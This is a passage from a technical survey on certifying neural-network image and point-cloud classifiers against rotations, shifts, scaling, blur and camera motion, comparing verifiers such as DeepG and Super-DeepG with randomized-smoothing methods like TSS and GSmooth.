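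A certified accuracy of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points when measured on 100 images, and about 1 point when measured on 10,000. The table therefore cannot show whether the standard robust network or the CGT network has the higher certified accuracy, though the CGT network is probably more accurate on unrotated images.

On MNIST within ±30°, Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 images in 0.40 seconds each. These were all the images the network labeled correctly, including twelve that DeepG had left undecided. The improvement came from narrower intervals. With 6° intervals, Super-DeepG certified 86 images and PWL certified 91, but with 1° intervals, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certified all 98. When the verifier is fast, splitting the range into smaller intervals is therefore more effective than using piecewise linear bounds.

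Super-DeepG also works on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes that is too large for DeepG and PWL. It certified 18% of 100 images for rotations within ±5°, taking 3.73 seconds per image. The network had no geometric training and was 59% accurate on unrotated images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a CGT network had a certified accuracy of 13.1% and was 26% accurate on unrotated images. With only 100 images in the Super-DeepG test, the two certified figures are too close to rank, but the difference in accuracy on unrotated images is large.

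### Why FGV stalls at 23%

On the standard robust CIFAR-10 network, FGV certified 6% of images with intervals of 0.002°, 19% with 0.0002° and 23% with 0.00002°. Narrowing the intervals by another factor of ten raised the time to 443 seconds per image, but certified accuracy stayed at 23%.

The main weakness is that constant bounds spread apart as they pass through the layers. At a weighted sum, the gap between the output's bounds is

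$$\text{output gap} = \sum_i |w_i| \times \text{gap of input } i.$$

Positive and negative weights could offset each other with the lines, but they cannot here. Suppose a pixel changes by 0.2 per degree. Over 0.00002°, its bounds are 0.000004 apart. If each of five layers multiplies that gap by ten, the scores' bounds end up 0.4 apart, which may be more than the correct class's lead. Unlike ordinary training, CGT penalizes this widening, so FGV does well on CGT networks.

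This explains why FGV needs such narrow intervals, but not why it stops improving. With exact arithmetic, the bounds should approach the true scores as the intervals shrink, so FGV should eventually certify at least the 65 images that DeepG does. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report the plateau but don't analyse its cause. Rounding might contribute, because over an interval of 0.000002°, a point 15 pixels from the centre moves by about 0.0000005 pixels, which is smaller than the gap between adjacent single-precision numbers near 15. But on MNIST, FGV levels off at 70% with intervals more than a hundred times wider, so rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

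### Runway images and other recent work

Several of these researchers work on aircraft that use cameras to find a runway. When a camera rolls, or turns around its viewing direction, the whole image rotates. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended PWL to camera movements and made it faster. For plain rotations of 5° on CIFAR-10, the time to compute the bounds fell from 910 to 99 seconds per image.

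They then tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible. It had no robustness training, and they certified only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for camera rotations of 1°. For rolls between 0° and 5°, they certified 61% of images on an MNIST benchmark network, 69% on a CIFAR-10 network and none on networks that recognize traffic signs. Verification was also slow for traffic signs. Across six kinds of camera movement, 178 runs reached the time limit.

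A landing system needs more than a class label, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues name object detection as the next step for Super-DeepG. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) applies geometric verification to controllers that act on camera images, where several transformations may affect several objects in the same scene.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a full landing pipeline in which a network locates the four corners of the runway and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. To find harmful roll angles, they used GeoRobust, a search method from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) that repeatedly divides the range and runs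 the system at sampled angles. It found more failures than gradient-based or random search. At distances under 2,600 metres, allowing rolls of about 15° was enough for GeoRobust to make the system fail on 90% of images.

GeoRobust assumes that the error changes at a limited rate, but unlike DeepG it never computes that limit. It is certain to find the worst angle only if the search continues indefinitely. The paper calls rolls of up to 45° at which the attacks find no failure a "guaranteed robustness zone", but such a search is an attack and can't prove that no failure exists. Within ten steps, GeoRobust narrowed the search to less than 20% of a ±15° range, and Theau and Ducoffe plan to run formal verifiers on the remaining regions.

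## Which transformations other than planar rotation can each approach certify?

The linear bounds that verifiers use for rotation also work for any transformation whose effect on each pixel can be written as a formula. The main limit is the number of parameters. Splitting each parameter's range into 20 pieces gives 20 cases to prove for one parameter and 8,000 for three.

Randomized smoothing needs a rule for how the attacker's transformation combines with the random one, so that the proof can compare the distribution of the random transformation's parameter before and after the attack. An invariant architecture needs the transformations to form a group that acts exactly on the data.

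| Change | Invariant architecture | Smoothing | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-pixel shift that wraps around | Exact | Exact | Check every shift |
| Shift that loses content | No group | Separate vote at every whole-pixel shift | Check every whole-pixel shift, split fractional ones |
| Scaling | Approximate on pixels | Up to 30% | 1–2% on small photographs and digits |
| Shear | Approximate on pixels | Needs checkpoints, as for rotation | About 2% |
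| Brightness and contrast | Exact without clipping | Wide ranges | Exact pixel formula, but loose in the network |
| Gaussian blur | No group | Exact | Needs bounds on the blur weights |
| Other blur, pixelation | No group | Learned surrogate | Needs a pixel formula |
| Smooth local deformation | Group too large | Needs a composition rule | About half a pixel |
| Rotation of a point cloud | Every rotation | Every turn about one axis, 10–15° about any axis | ±60° about one axis, ±5° about three |
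| Camera motion | No group on photographs | Needs a 3D model | A few degrees, or a 3D model |

### Shifts, scaling and shear

Shifts that wrap around at the edges form a group, and a convolutional network with wrap-around padding, a stride of 1 and pooling over all positions is exactly invariant to them. If a shift pushes pixels off the edge instead, it can't be undone, so such shifts don't form a group.

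The way the image border is filled also affects smoothing against shifts. In the TSS framework, Li and colleagues round random shifts to whole pixels and treat two successive shifts as adding up if the border is filled by reflection, but not if it is filled with black. However, ordinary reflection does not restore pixels that a shift pushes out of the image. Moving the row *abc* one pixel to the right gives *aab*, and moving it back gives *abb*. The proof is therefore exact only when pixels wrap around.

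Whole-pixel shifts can be certified with any padding by checking each one, and 1,245 of them are shorter than 20 pixels. For this range, *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 65.0% with such a check, 80.8% with TSS and 82.2% with its own smoothing method. The methods certify different classifiers, so these differences do not show which method gives the stronger proof. A 20-pixel shift can also push most of a 32-pixel image out of the frame, so the result depends heavily on the padding.

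Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation, so a verifier must bound the resulting pixel values. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues divided the range of shifts of up to one pixel in each direction into 100 small squares, and Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 MNIST digits in 1.34 seconds each.

Scaling and shear have one parameter each. To fill pixel (i, j), a program reads the original image at (i/λ, j/λ) for scaling by λ and at (i − mj, j) for shear by m. The rest of the method is the same as for rotation. Super-DeepG was tested on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For scaling within ±1%, it certified 75 of the 79 images that the network classified correctly, and for shear within ±2%, it certified 69 of 72.

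Smoothing has certified much wider ranges of scaling than verification has. For scale changes of up to 30% on CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 58.8% for TSS, which uses smoothing, and 0% for DeepG, which uses verification. An architecture can't be exactly invariant to scaling, because shrinking a pixel image removes detail that enlarging it does not restore.

### Brightness, contrast and blur

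A change of contrast by a factor a > 0 and of brightness by b turns each pixel value x into ax + b. Two such changes combine into a third, and each has an inverse. Subtracting the image's mean x̄ and dividing by its standard deviation s removes the change exactly:

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\bar x+b)}{a s} = \frac{x-\bar x}{s}.$$

A network that starts with this step is invariant without sampling or verification. The guarantee fails if the camera or file format clips values at black or white, because clipping destroys information. Clipping also breaks the composition rule for smoothing.

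Without clipping, smoothing handles these changes well. Hao and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 82.4% for TSS on CIFAR-10 when both parameters vary by up to 0.4, and 0% for DeepG. The pixel formula is linear in a and b, so linear bounds can represent it exactly. DeepG's looseness over such wide ranges must therefore come from bounding the network's layers.

Gaussian blur suits randomized smoothing because applying two blurs in sequence is equivalent to a single blur whose squared radius is the sum of theirs. Further blurring cannot reverse a blur, so blurs do not form a group that an invariant architecture could use.

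### GSmooth: learning a composition rule

Defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation have no simple rule for combining two applications. GSmooth trains a surrogate, an image-to-image network that imitates the transformation, in the form

$$\tau(\theta,x) = H\bigl(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\bigr).$$

F₁ encodes the strength θ of the transformation, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the transformed image. In practice, F₁ is linear, with matrix A₁. For each vote, the smoothed classifier draws a random strength with standard deviation σ₁, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the sum of the codes, and classifies the image that H produces.

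If an attack of strength ξ moved the image's code by exactly A₁ξ, the attacker's strength and the random one would simply add up. Real transformations deviate from this. Write y_ξ for the attacked image. The deviation is

$$D(\xi) = \frac{\partial F_2(y_\xi)}{\partial \xi} - A_1.$$

The noise on the code absorbs this deviation, much as pixel noise absorbs interpolation error in the nested vote of Fischer and colleagues. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the leading class's probability and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The label then stays the same for every attack strength up to

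$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}{2M},\qquad M=\max_\xi\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\|D(\xi)\|^2}{\sigma_2^2}}.$$

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and σ₁ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if D is zero. If D has norm 0.2 and σ₂ is 0.1, the radius falls to 0.45.

This certificate applies to the surrogate, but a second theorem extends it to the real transformation. If the surrogate's output is always within a small distance ε of the real output, the true radius exceeds R(1 − Aε), where A does not depend on the classifier. Both M and ε must be valid over the whole range of strengths. Hao and colleagues compute M by optimizing over ξ, but an ordinary search can stop below the maximum, so a strict proof needs guaranteed upper bounds on both M and ε.

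On CIFAR-10, GSmooth reached certified accuracies of 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. Its accuracy under an attack adapted to the method was 49.2% for pixelation and 25.5% for defocus blur, close to the certified figures. An ordinary network's accuracy under attack was 38.2% and 16.6%, respectively. Hand-derived bounds do better where they exist. For rotation within 10°, TSS, which uses such a bound, certified 70.6%, compared with 65.6% for GSmooth.

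### Smooth local deformations

A local deformation gives every pixel its own displacement, so deforming even a small image involves more than a thousand parameters, far too many to verify by splitting their ranges. Invariance to all smooth deformations would be undesirable, because a series of small bends can turn a 1 into a 7.

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, limit the deformation so that no pixel moves by more than δ horizontally or vertically and the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in either direction.

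The first limit gives a range for each pixel. The pixel takes its value from a point in a small square, which the grid lines cut into pieces. Because interpolation within each grid cell is linear along horizontal and vertical lines, the highest and lowest values lie at the corners of these pieces, and the program checks those corners. For grey images, the resulting ranges are exact.

These ranges still allow neighbouring pixels to move in opposite directions. To use the second limit, the method bounds each pixel's value by planes that depend on its displacement, and adds the limit on neighbours to a linear programme. In the paper's example, the margin is at least

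$$0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v,$$

where v and w are the horizontal displacements of two neighbouring pixels, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Without the second limit, the worst case is w = −0.5 and v = 0.5, which gives −0.125, and the proof fails. If v and w may differ by at most 0.25, the worst case is v = −0.25, which gives 0.0625, and the proof succeeds.

For one MNIST network and δ = 0.4, DeepPoly certified 6% of images without the limit on neighbours, 40% with γ = 0.1 and 77% with γ = 0.001. A slower mixed-integer solver certified 89%, 91% and 99% in the same three settings. On a small CIFAR-10 network, setting γ = 0.001 instead of no limit raised the solver's rate from 38% to 69%, and from 32% to 53% when δ was 0.5.

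The higher rates cover far fewer deformations. With γ = 0.001, displacements at opposite corners of an MNIST image can differ by only about 0.05 pixels in each direction, so the deformation is almost a uniform shift. Large rotations are also excluded, because a turn of even 10° moves a point 14 pixels from the centre by 2.4 pixels. Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialized methods for rotation.

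### Rotating point clouds in three dimensions

Point clouds have no pixel grid, which helps all three approaches. Architectures based on distances are exactly invariant to rotation, smoothing can compose two rotations without interpolation error, and a verifier only has to bound smooth functions of the angle. Shifts and changes of scale are even easier to certify, because the usual preprocessing centres each cloud and scales it to a unit sphere, which makes the classifier invariant to both.

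3DCertify, the verifier that Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) present in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, replaces each point's curved path by a straight line and bounds the error. If t is the middle of the angle interval and r the point's distance from the axis, the error is at most

$$\tfrac12\, r\,(\theta-t)^2,$$

with angles in radians. For a 2° interval this is about 0.00015r. The program uses interval arithmetic to obtain a valid, somewhat looser bound, and then passes the lines to DeepPoly.

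Lorenz and colleagues tested 3DCertify on PointNet, a standard point-cloud network, with 64 points per object and 40 object classes. It certified 95.7% of correctly classified objects for rotations of ±60° about the vertical axis, 73.9% for ±10° about each of two axes, and 58.7% for ±5° about each of three. Much of the difference in range comes from having to split each axis's range into small pieces and check every combination. With 2° pieces, ±60° requires 60 cases for one axis but 216,000 for three.

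Larger point clouds are also harder to certify because PointNet takes a maximum over all points, and the bounds on this step become looser as points are added. For ±3° without splitting, the certification rate fell from 97.5% with 16 points to 37.1% with 1,024.

*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) extended transformation-specific smoothing to point clouds. Angles about a fixed axis add exactly, so a vote over normally distributed angles gives the same certificate as in the ideal planar case. On PointNet with 64 points, certified accuracy was 81.3% for any rotation about the vertical axis (±180°).

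Rotations about different axes do not add up in this way, so TPC adds noise to the coordinates and places checkpoints over both axes and angles. A rotation by ω radians moves the whole cloud x by at most ω‖x‖, which makes the distance between checkpoints easy to bound. Certified accuracy for rotations about any axis was 78.5% within 5°, 69.2% within 10° and 55.5% within 15°.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) had earlier used a vote over three random angles and computed the certified radius as if the angles added up. By the argument in TPC, this calculation is valid for rotations about a fixed axis but not for rotations about several axes.

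TPC's advantage over bound-based verification grows with the difficulty of the task. For rotations of ±60° about one axis, Chu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 83.8% for TPC and 81.0% for bound-based verification. The figures are 69.2% and 49.6% for ±5° about three axes, and 90.5% and 32.3% for ±3° about one axis with 1,024 points. TPC's guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

These rates may not hold on other data. Both sets of experiments above used ModelNet40. *3DeformRS* (2022), which also uses smoothing, found that PointNet did far better than other networks against rotation on that dataset, but not on ScanObjectNN.

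### Camera motion

A photograph does not show the far side of an object, so it does not determine how the object would look if rotated in three dimensions. Certifying robustness to a change of viewpoint therefore requires information about the scene beyond the photograph.

Turning a camera about its own centre is an exception, because the new view does not depend on how far away things are. Durand and colleagues derive where each pixel comes from. For a sideways turn by ψ, with focal length f and image centre x_c, the pixel in column u takes its value from column

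$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi}.$$

A similar formula gives the row, and piecewise linear bounds then work as before. If the camera also changes position, the method assumes a flat scene, such as a road sign, at a known distance.

For one MNIST network, the certified share was 76% for sideways turns from 0° to 1°, 25% for 0° to 5°, and zero for 0° to 10°. How the border is filled matters here too. On CIFAR-10, the certified share for turns of up to 2.5° was 34% with black borders and 42% with reflected ones.

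Certifying against camera motion in scenes with depth requires a 3D model. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu and colleagues (2023) use a dense point cloud of the scene and avoid many projections by adding noise to the pixels instead of to the camera's position. They report about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected frames. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a camera-motion benchmark with lower and upper bounds for every pixel under very small movements.

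*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes such bounds over continuous ranges of camera positions and rotations, for scenes made of up to 750,000 Gaussian splats (soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs). Because the method bounds only the images, certifying a classifier still requires a network verifier. The result is also only as accurate as the 3D model.

Work in 2026 has moved from certifying labels to certifying positions and actions. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) constructs a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a certified error bound, if a known target is fully visible and nothing else clutters the view. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) encloses all the images an uncertain camera pose can produce and uses this enclosure to certify a set of possible poses. *Probabilistic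 Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies to robots that act on camera images. It calibrates on random camera errors within ±1° and ±1 mm along each axis, so its guarantee is statistical and does not cover the worst error in that range.

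## Which approach covers rotation combined with pixel noise?

An attacker who can rotate a photograph can usually also alter its pixels slightly. For quarter turns, an exactly invariant network with a pixel-noise certificate covers both changes. For a range of angles, the published certified accuracies for the combination come from transformation-specific smoothing (TSS). Verifiers could handle the combination with a simple change to their pixel bounds, but no published results appear to exist.

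### One change or both

A union of threats lets the attacker choose either a rotation or noise. A composition lets the attacker apply both to the same image. Write x(θ) for the image rotated by θ, and δ for noise with Euclidean length below r. The union contains the images x(θ) and x + δ, and the composition contains the images

$$x(\theta)+\delta.$$

For the union, an image needs one certificate for rotation and one for noise. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 80% for rotation and 70% for noise, its certified accuracy for the union is between 50% and 70%, depending on how much the two sets of certified images overlap. Both certificates must apply to the same classifier, so certifying one classifier that votes over random angles and another that votes over noisy pixels does not guarantee robustness to the union. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* cites studies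 showing that augmentation against pixel noise tends to make a network less robust to rotation, and vice versa, so training can also make the union harder to certify.

Separate certificates for rotation and pixel noise do not prove robustness to the two combined. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0, and rotation can reduce this lead by up to 0.7 and noise by up to 0.5. Each attack alone leaves a positive lead, but together they can reduce it to −0.2. The rotated image with added noise, x(θ) + δ, is neither a pure rotation of x nor close to x, so it lies outside both certified sets.

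Li and colleagues measured this effect on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For rotations within ±30°, their strongest attack left an accuracy of 21.4%. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% lowered it to 9.0%, and adding noise of length 0.05 lowered it to 0.4%. Noise of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by less than a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale.

### Exact symmetry plus noise

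Suppose a classifier f gives class c to every image within distance r of x, and is invariant under a group. If the attacker adds noise first and then applies a group element g, invariance alone is enough:

$$f(g(x+\delta)) = f(x+\delta) = c.$$

If the attacker applies g first, the classifier receives gx + δ. By invariance, this image has the same label as g⁻¹(gx + δ). If the group also preserves distances, then

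$$\|g^{-1}(gx+\delta)-x\| = \|(gx+\delta)-gx\| = \|\delta\| < r,$$

so the label is again c, with the same radius. The attacker may even alternate between group elements and noise, as long as the lengths of all the noise add up to less than r. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* calls this kind of guarantee, a certified ball extended to all its transformed copies, an orbit-based certificate.

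Quarter turns of a square image only move pixel values to new positions, so they preserve both the Euclidean distance between two images and the largest difference at any pixel. If a classifier is invariant to these turns, a noise certificate with radius 0.5 for the upright photograph also holds with the same radius at 90°, 180° and 270°.

If the noise certificate comes from smoothing, the smoothed classifier has to be invariant, not just the network inside it. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* proves that Gaussian smoothing preserves invariance under permutations, which include quarter turns of the pixel grid. This holds because reordering the pixels does not change the distribution of noise that is independent and equally strong at every pixel.

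An interpolated rotation by 17° meets neither condition, because networks are only approximately invariant to it and interpolation does not preserve distances. Interpolation spreads a change in a single pixel over several neighbours and shrinks its Euclidean length to about two thirds on average. Rotating the image back does not restore the original, so we cannot trace gx + δ back to an image within r of x, which the proof requires.

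Rotating a point cloud requires no interpolation, so for point clouds the invariance argument covers every angle. However, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) finds that exactly invariant models are more sensitive to noise.

### Smoothing against rotation, brightness and noise

TSS already uses pixel noise to certify rotation, so it needs only a short extension to cover both together. Every rotated image lies within distance M_S of the image rotated to some checkpoint, one of the angles at which TSS takes its vote. If the attacker also adds noise of length up to r, the distance grows to at most M_S + r.

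For brightness, the vote also adds one random shift to all the pixels of each noisy copy. Let σ be the standard deviation of the pixel noise, σ_b that of the brightness shift, and b₀ the largest shift the attacker may use. Li and colleagues prove that the label stays the same if

$$\sigma\min_i\Phi^{-1}(p_i) > \sqrt{(M_S+r)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_b^2}\,b_0^2},$$

where p_i is the proven share of votes for the class at checkpoint i. The brightness term enters as a square because the random brightness shift is independent of the pixel noise.

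With their CIFAR-10 settings (σ = 0.05, σ_b = 0.2 and M_S = 0.05), the condition requires 84% of the votes at every checkpoint for rotation alone. Brightness changes of up to 10% raise this to 87%, and noise of length 0.05 raises it to 98%.

The table gives certified accuracies in per cent for the three threats. The last column shows the accuracy of an ordinary network under the strongest attack that combines all three changes.

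| Dataset and angles | Brightness range | Rotation | Rotation and brightness | Rotation, brightness and noise of 0.05 | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | ±20% | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | ±10% | 70.6 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | ±20% | 63.6 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | ±20% | 30.4 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 14.0 |

Adding pixel noise to the rotation lowers accuracy by about six percentage points on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet. This is probably because the ImageNet classifier uses smoothing noise with σ = 0.5, ten times as much as on CIFAR-10, so an attack of length 0.05 is small in comparison.

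On ImageNet, smoothing also helps more against the composition than against rotation alone. The smoothed and ordinary networks had nearly the same accuracy when attacked with rotation alone, but when the attack combined all three changes, the smoothed network had 36.4% accuracy and the ordinary one had 14.0%.

A noise budget of 0.05 is small, and it can't be increased much on CIFAR-10. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the provable radius is only about 3σ, or 0.15. Rotation takes up 0.05 of that, which leaves at most 0.1 for the attacker's noise. A larger σ would allow more noise but, as usual, would reduce accuracy.

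The theorem assumes that the noise comes after the rotation. It also covers noise that comes first, with a slightly smaller budget. Interpolation is linear, so rotating x + δ gives the rotated x plus the rotated δ. Each new pixel is an average with total weight at most 1. Conversely, the total weight with which one original pixel enters the new image is at most

$$1+4(1-\cos\theta)(1-\sin\theta)$$

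for angles between 0° and 90°, and this never exceeds 1.35. The growth in the noise's length is at most the square root of that number, or about 16%. A certificate for noise of 0.05 after the rotation therefore covers noise of 0.043 before it.

Adding brightness changes takes little extra computation because two brightness shifts combine exactly, so the vote can account for them. A second transformation that needs interpolation, such as scaling, requires its own checkpoints. Combining 556 angles with 556 scale factors would require 309,136 votes per image. Li and colleagues therefore focus on combinations of few transformations, and add that images with more than two are often hard even for people to recognize.

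### General Lipschitz smoothing

Blur, brightness, contrast and whole-pixel shifts are all resolvable, meaning that applying one of them twice has the same effect as applying it once with different parameters. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the four combined and certify 32.8% of ImageNet images for moderate ranges. Other combinations would need new formulas.

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, replace the formulas with a numerical procedure that works for any composition of resolvable transformations. Let q be the smoothed classifier's combined score for all the wrong classes, between 0 and 1, and let q₀ be its value on the unchanged image. As the attack grows from nothing (t = 0) to full strength (t = 1), the procedure limits how fast q can rise:

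$$\frac{dq}{dt} \le p(q)\,g(t).$$

Dividing by p(q) and integrating gives a condition under which q cannot reach one half:

$$\int_{q_0}^{1/2}\frac{dq}{p(q)} > \int_0^1 g(t)\,dt.$$

The left side is the distance q would have to rise, and the right side is the most the attack can raise it. For a single additive parameter and Gaussian smoothing, this reduces to the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(1 − q₀).

On 500 ImageNet images, the method reached these certified accuracies, in per cent. A dash means that the paper gives no TSS result.

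| Changes | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast × 0.6–1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62 | 59 |
| Brightness ±0.2, shift ±56 pixels | 46 | 2 |
| Contrast × 0.8–1.2, shift ±25 pixels | 9 | – |
| Contrast × 0.8–1.2, brightness ±0.2, shift ±15 pixels | 6 | – |
| Shift ±3 pixels, blur 1–3, brightness ±0.1, contrast × 0.95–1.05 | 20 | – |

Korzh and colleagues attribute the low figures for contrast combined with shifts to too much smoothing. The correct class often scores below one half, and then the theorem doesn't apply. They also estimate p and g from samples, so a strict certificate must account for the numerical error.

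Korzh and colleagues' method does not yet cover rotation combined with pixel noise. Interpolated rotation is not resolvable, and they leave non-resolvable transformations to future work. Their experiments also don't include an attacker who adds pixel noise.

### Widening a verifier's bounds

For verifiers, pixel noise is the easy part. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, a limit on the change in each pixel translates directly into bounds that a verifier can use, whereas a rotation needs a tool such as DeepG to compute them. Suppose DeepG has bounded a pixel by two lines for a range of angles. If noise may then change each pixel by up to ε, the new bounds are

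$$\underline{a}\theta+\underline{b}-\varepsilon \;\le\; p \;\le\; \overline{a}\theta+\overline{b}+\varepsilon.$$

The same bounds cover noise added before the rotation, because an average of changes no larger than ε is also no larger than ε. Yang and colleagues use constant bounds for rotation, and these can be widened in the same way, including during training.

The earlier example with two equal pixels shows how rotation and noise compete for the same margin. The network's lead was 0.3 − 2 ReLU(p₁ − p₂), and the linear bounds allowed p₁ − p₂ to reach 0.1. With noise, the difference may reach 0.1 + 2ε, so the proven lead is

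$$0.3-2(0.1+2\varepsilon) = 0.1-4\varepsilon.$$

The proof works for ε below 0.025, or about 6 steps on the 0–255 scale. The true limit is 0.075, because the pixels are always equal without noise. Splitting the angle range in half reduces the looseness from 0.1 to 0.025 and raises the provable limit to 0.0625. Splitting therefore leaves more of the margin for noise, but it cannot reduce the 4ε that the noise takes up.

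This noise differs from the Euclidean noise in the TSS experiments. If each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to 0.05, the changed image can be a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the original, far outside a ball of radius 0.05. Results for the two threats would therefore not be directly comparable.

Adding pixel noise doesn't increase the number of cases a verifier must check, but each additional geometric parameter multiplies it. The next table starts from Super-DeepG's best time for ±10° rotation, 1.90 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and assumes that every parameter is split into 20 intervals and every case takes the same time.

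| Parameters | Cases | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 20 | 1.9 seconds |
| Rotation, scaling | 400 | 38 seconds |
| Rotation, scaling, shear | 8,000 | 13 minutes |
| Rotation, scaling, shear, horizontal shift | 160,000 | 4.2 hours |

These times are optimistic, because bounding a pixel over several parameters takes longer than over one. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues note that compositions fit Super-DeepG's mathematical framework, but do not work out the details. For large ImageNet networks, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* tests rotation, shifts and scaling together, but its search can miss failures.

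### Extending ±45° to the full circle

Exact quarter-turn invariance can reduce the range of angles that a proof must cover. The following argument comes directly from the definitions, and no published system appears to use it.

Let T_θ be rotation by θ with interpolation, and Q an exact quarter turn. On a square frame with the pivot at its centre,

$$T_{\theta+90^\circ}(x) = Q\,T_\theta(x),$$

because each pixel on either side takes its value from the same point of the original. Any angle φ equals θ + 90°k, with k a whole number and θ between −45° and 45°. For example, 130° is 40° plus one quarter turn. If f is invariant under Q and has a certificate for class c from −45° to 45°, then

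$$f(T_\varphi(x)) = f(Q^kT_\theta(x)) = f(T_\theta(x)) = c.$$

The certificate therefore covers the full circle. A certificate for only ±10° would also cover ±10° around 90°, 180° and 270°, but not the angles in between.

The pivot has to be exact. In an image 32 pixels wide, with pixels numbered from 0, the centre is at 15.5. A program that rotates about pixel 16 in both directions produces a quarter turn that is off by one pixel, and the equation fails. If the photograph may already have undergone a quarter turn before the smaller rotation, the proof also needs

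$$T_\theta(Qx) = Q\,T_\theta(x).$$

This holds if the interpolation and the padding treat all four sides alike, as bilinear interpolation with black borders does.

Pixel noise fits into the same argument. Suppose the certificate from −45° to 45° also allows noise of length up to r, as a TSS certificate can. Then

$$f(T_\varphi(x)+\delta) = f(T_\theta(x)+Q^{-k}\delta) = c,$$

since the quarter turn does not change the length of δ. The widened bounds of a verifier work in the same way, because a quarter turn does not change the largest pixel change either.

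Smoothing can already certify the required range of rotations. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 21.8% of images for rotations within ±45° combined with brightness changes of up to 20%. Their network was not invariant to quarter turns, so this figure does not cover the full circle. One could make the network invariant by averaging its scores over the four quarter turns and then smooth the result, but the accuracy might change.

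The saving in computation depends on the network. With intervals of 1°, the proof covers 90 cases instead of 360, but averaging requires four network evaluations per case instead of one, which cancels the saving. A G-CNN also computes four maps per filter, so it saves time only if it needs fewer filters than an ordinary network. Mirror symmetry extends the certificate to mirrored photographs but doesn't halve the range again, because it relates a photograph tilted to the left to its mirror image tilted to the right.

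### Running a verifier on a G-CNN

To use this argument with bound propagation, a verifier has to process an equivariant network. In 2022, *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* stated that no white-box certificates, which use a network's weights, existed for rotation-invariant models. Later work does not appear to have produced any for rotation-equivariant CNNs.

Two papers come close to covering rotation combined with pixel noise. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* assesses group-equivariant networks with CLEVER, a score for how much pixel noise a network can withstand. CLEVER uses sampled gradients to estimate the steepest slope of the network's scores near an image. The samples can miss a steeper point, so the result is not a proof. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies an equivariant CNN that predicts the rotation angle of a digit. Its certificates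 cover Euclidean pixel noise and use smoothing, not bounds on the layers. The average certified radius was 1.76 times that of an earlier smoothing method.

No basic obstacle seems to explain the lack of results, because a G-CNN is equivalent to an ordinary convolutional network with repeated weights. A lifting layer with 16 filters in four orientations becomes an ordinary layer with 64 filters. Later layers become ordinary convolutions from 64 maps to 64 maps. The resulting network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, which verifiers can already handle.

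Averaging over orientations and positions in the final pooling step does not loosen the linear bounds, because an average is a weighted sum. Max pooling does loosen them, as Lorenz and colleagues found with PointNet. The network must also meet the stride condition in every layer, because the verifier would check only the angles from −45° to 45° and rely on exact invariance for the rest.

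## How have rotation-equivariant networks fared under spatial attacks?

There are no certificates for rotation-equivariant CNNs, so evidence of how they behave between quarter turns comes from attacks. In most tests they did better than ordinary networks, but the architecture alone gave little protection. Networks equivariant to quarter turns and trained without rotated images were less than 20% accurate on CIFAR-10 against rotations of up to 30° combined with small shifts. Adding rotated images to the training set helped far more than changing the architecture, and doing both helped most.

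### The first direct test

Dumont and colleagues tested three designs in 2018. G-CNNs have exact symmetry under quarter turns and mirror images. Harmonic Networks use circular harmonics to cover all angles, at least on a continuous plane, and Oriented Response Networks rotate their filters during the convolution. The researchers compared each design with an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, about 34,000 on MNIST and 2.6 million on CIFAR-10.

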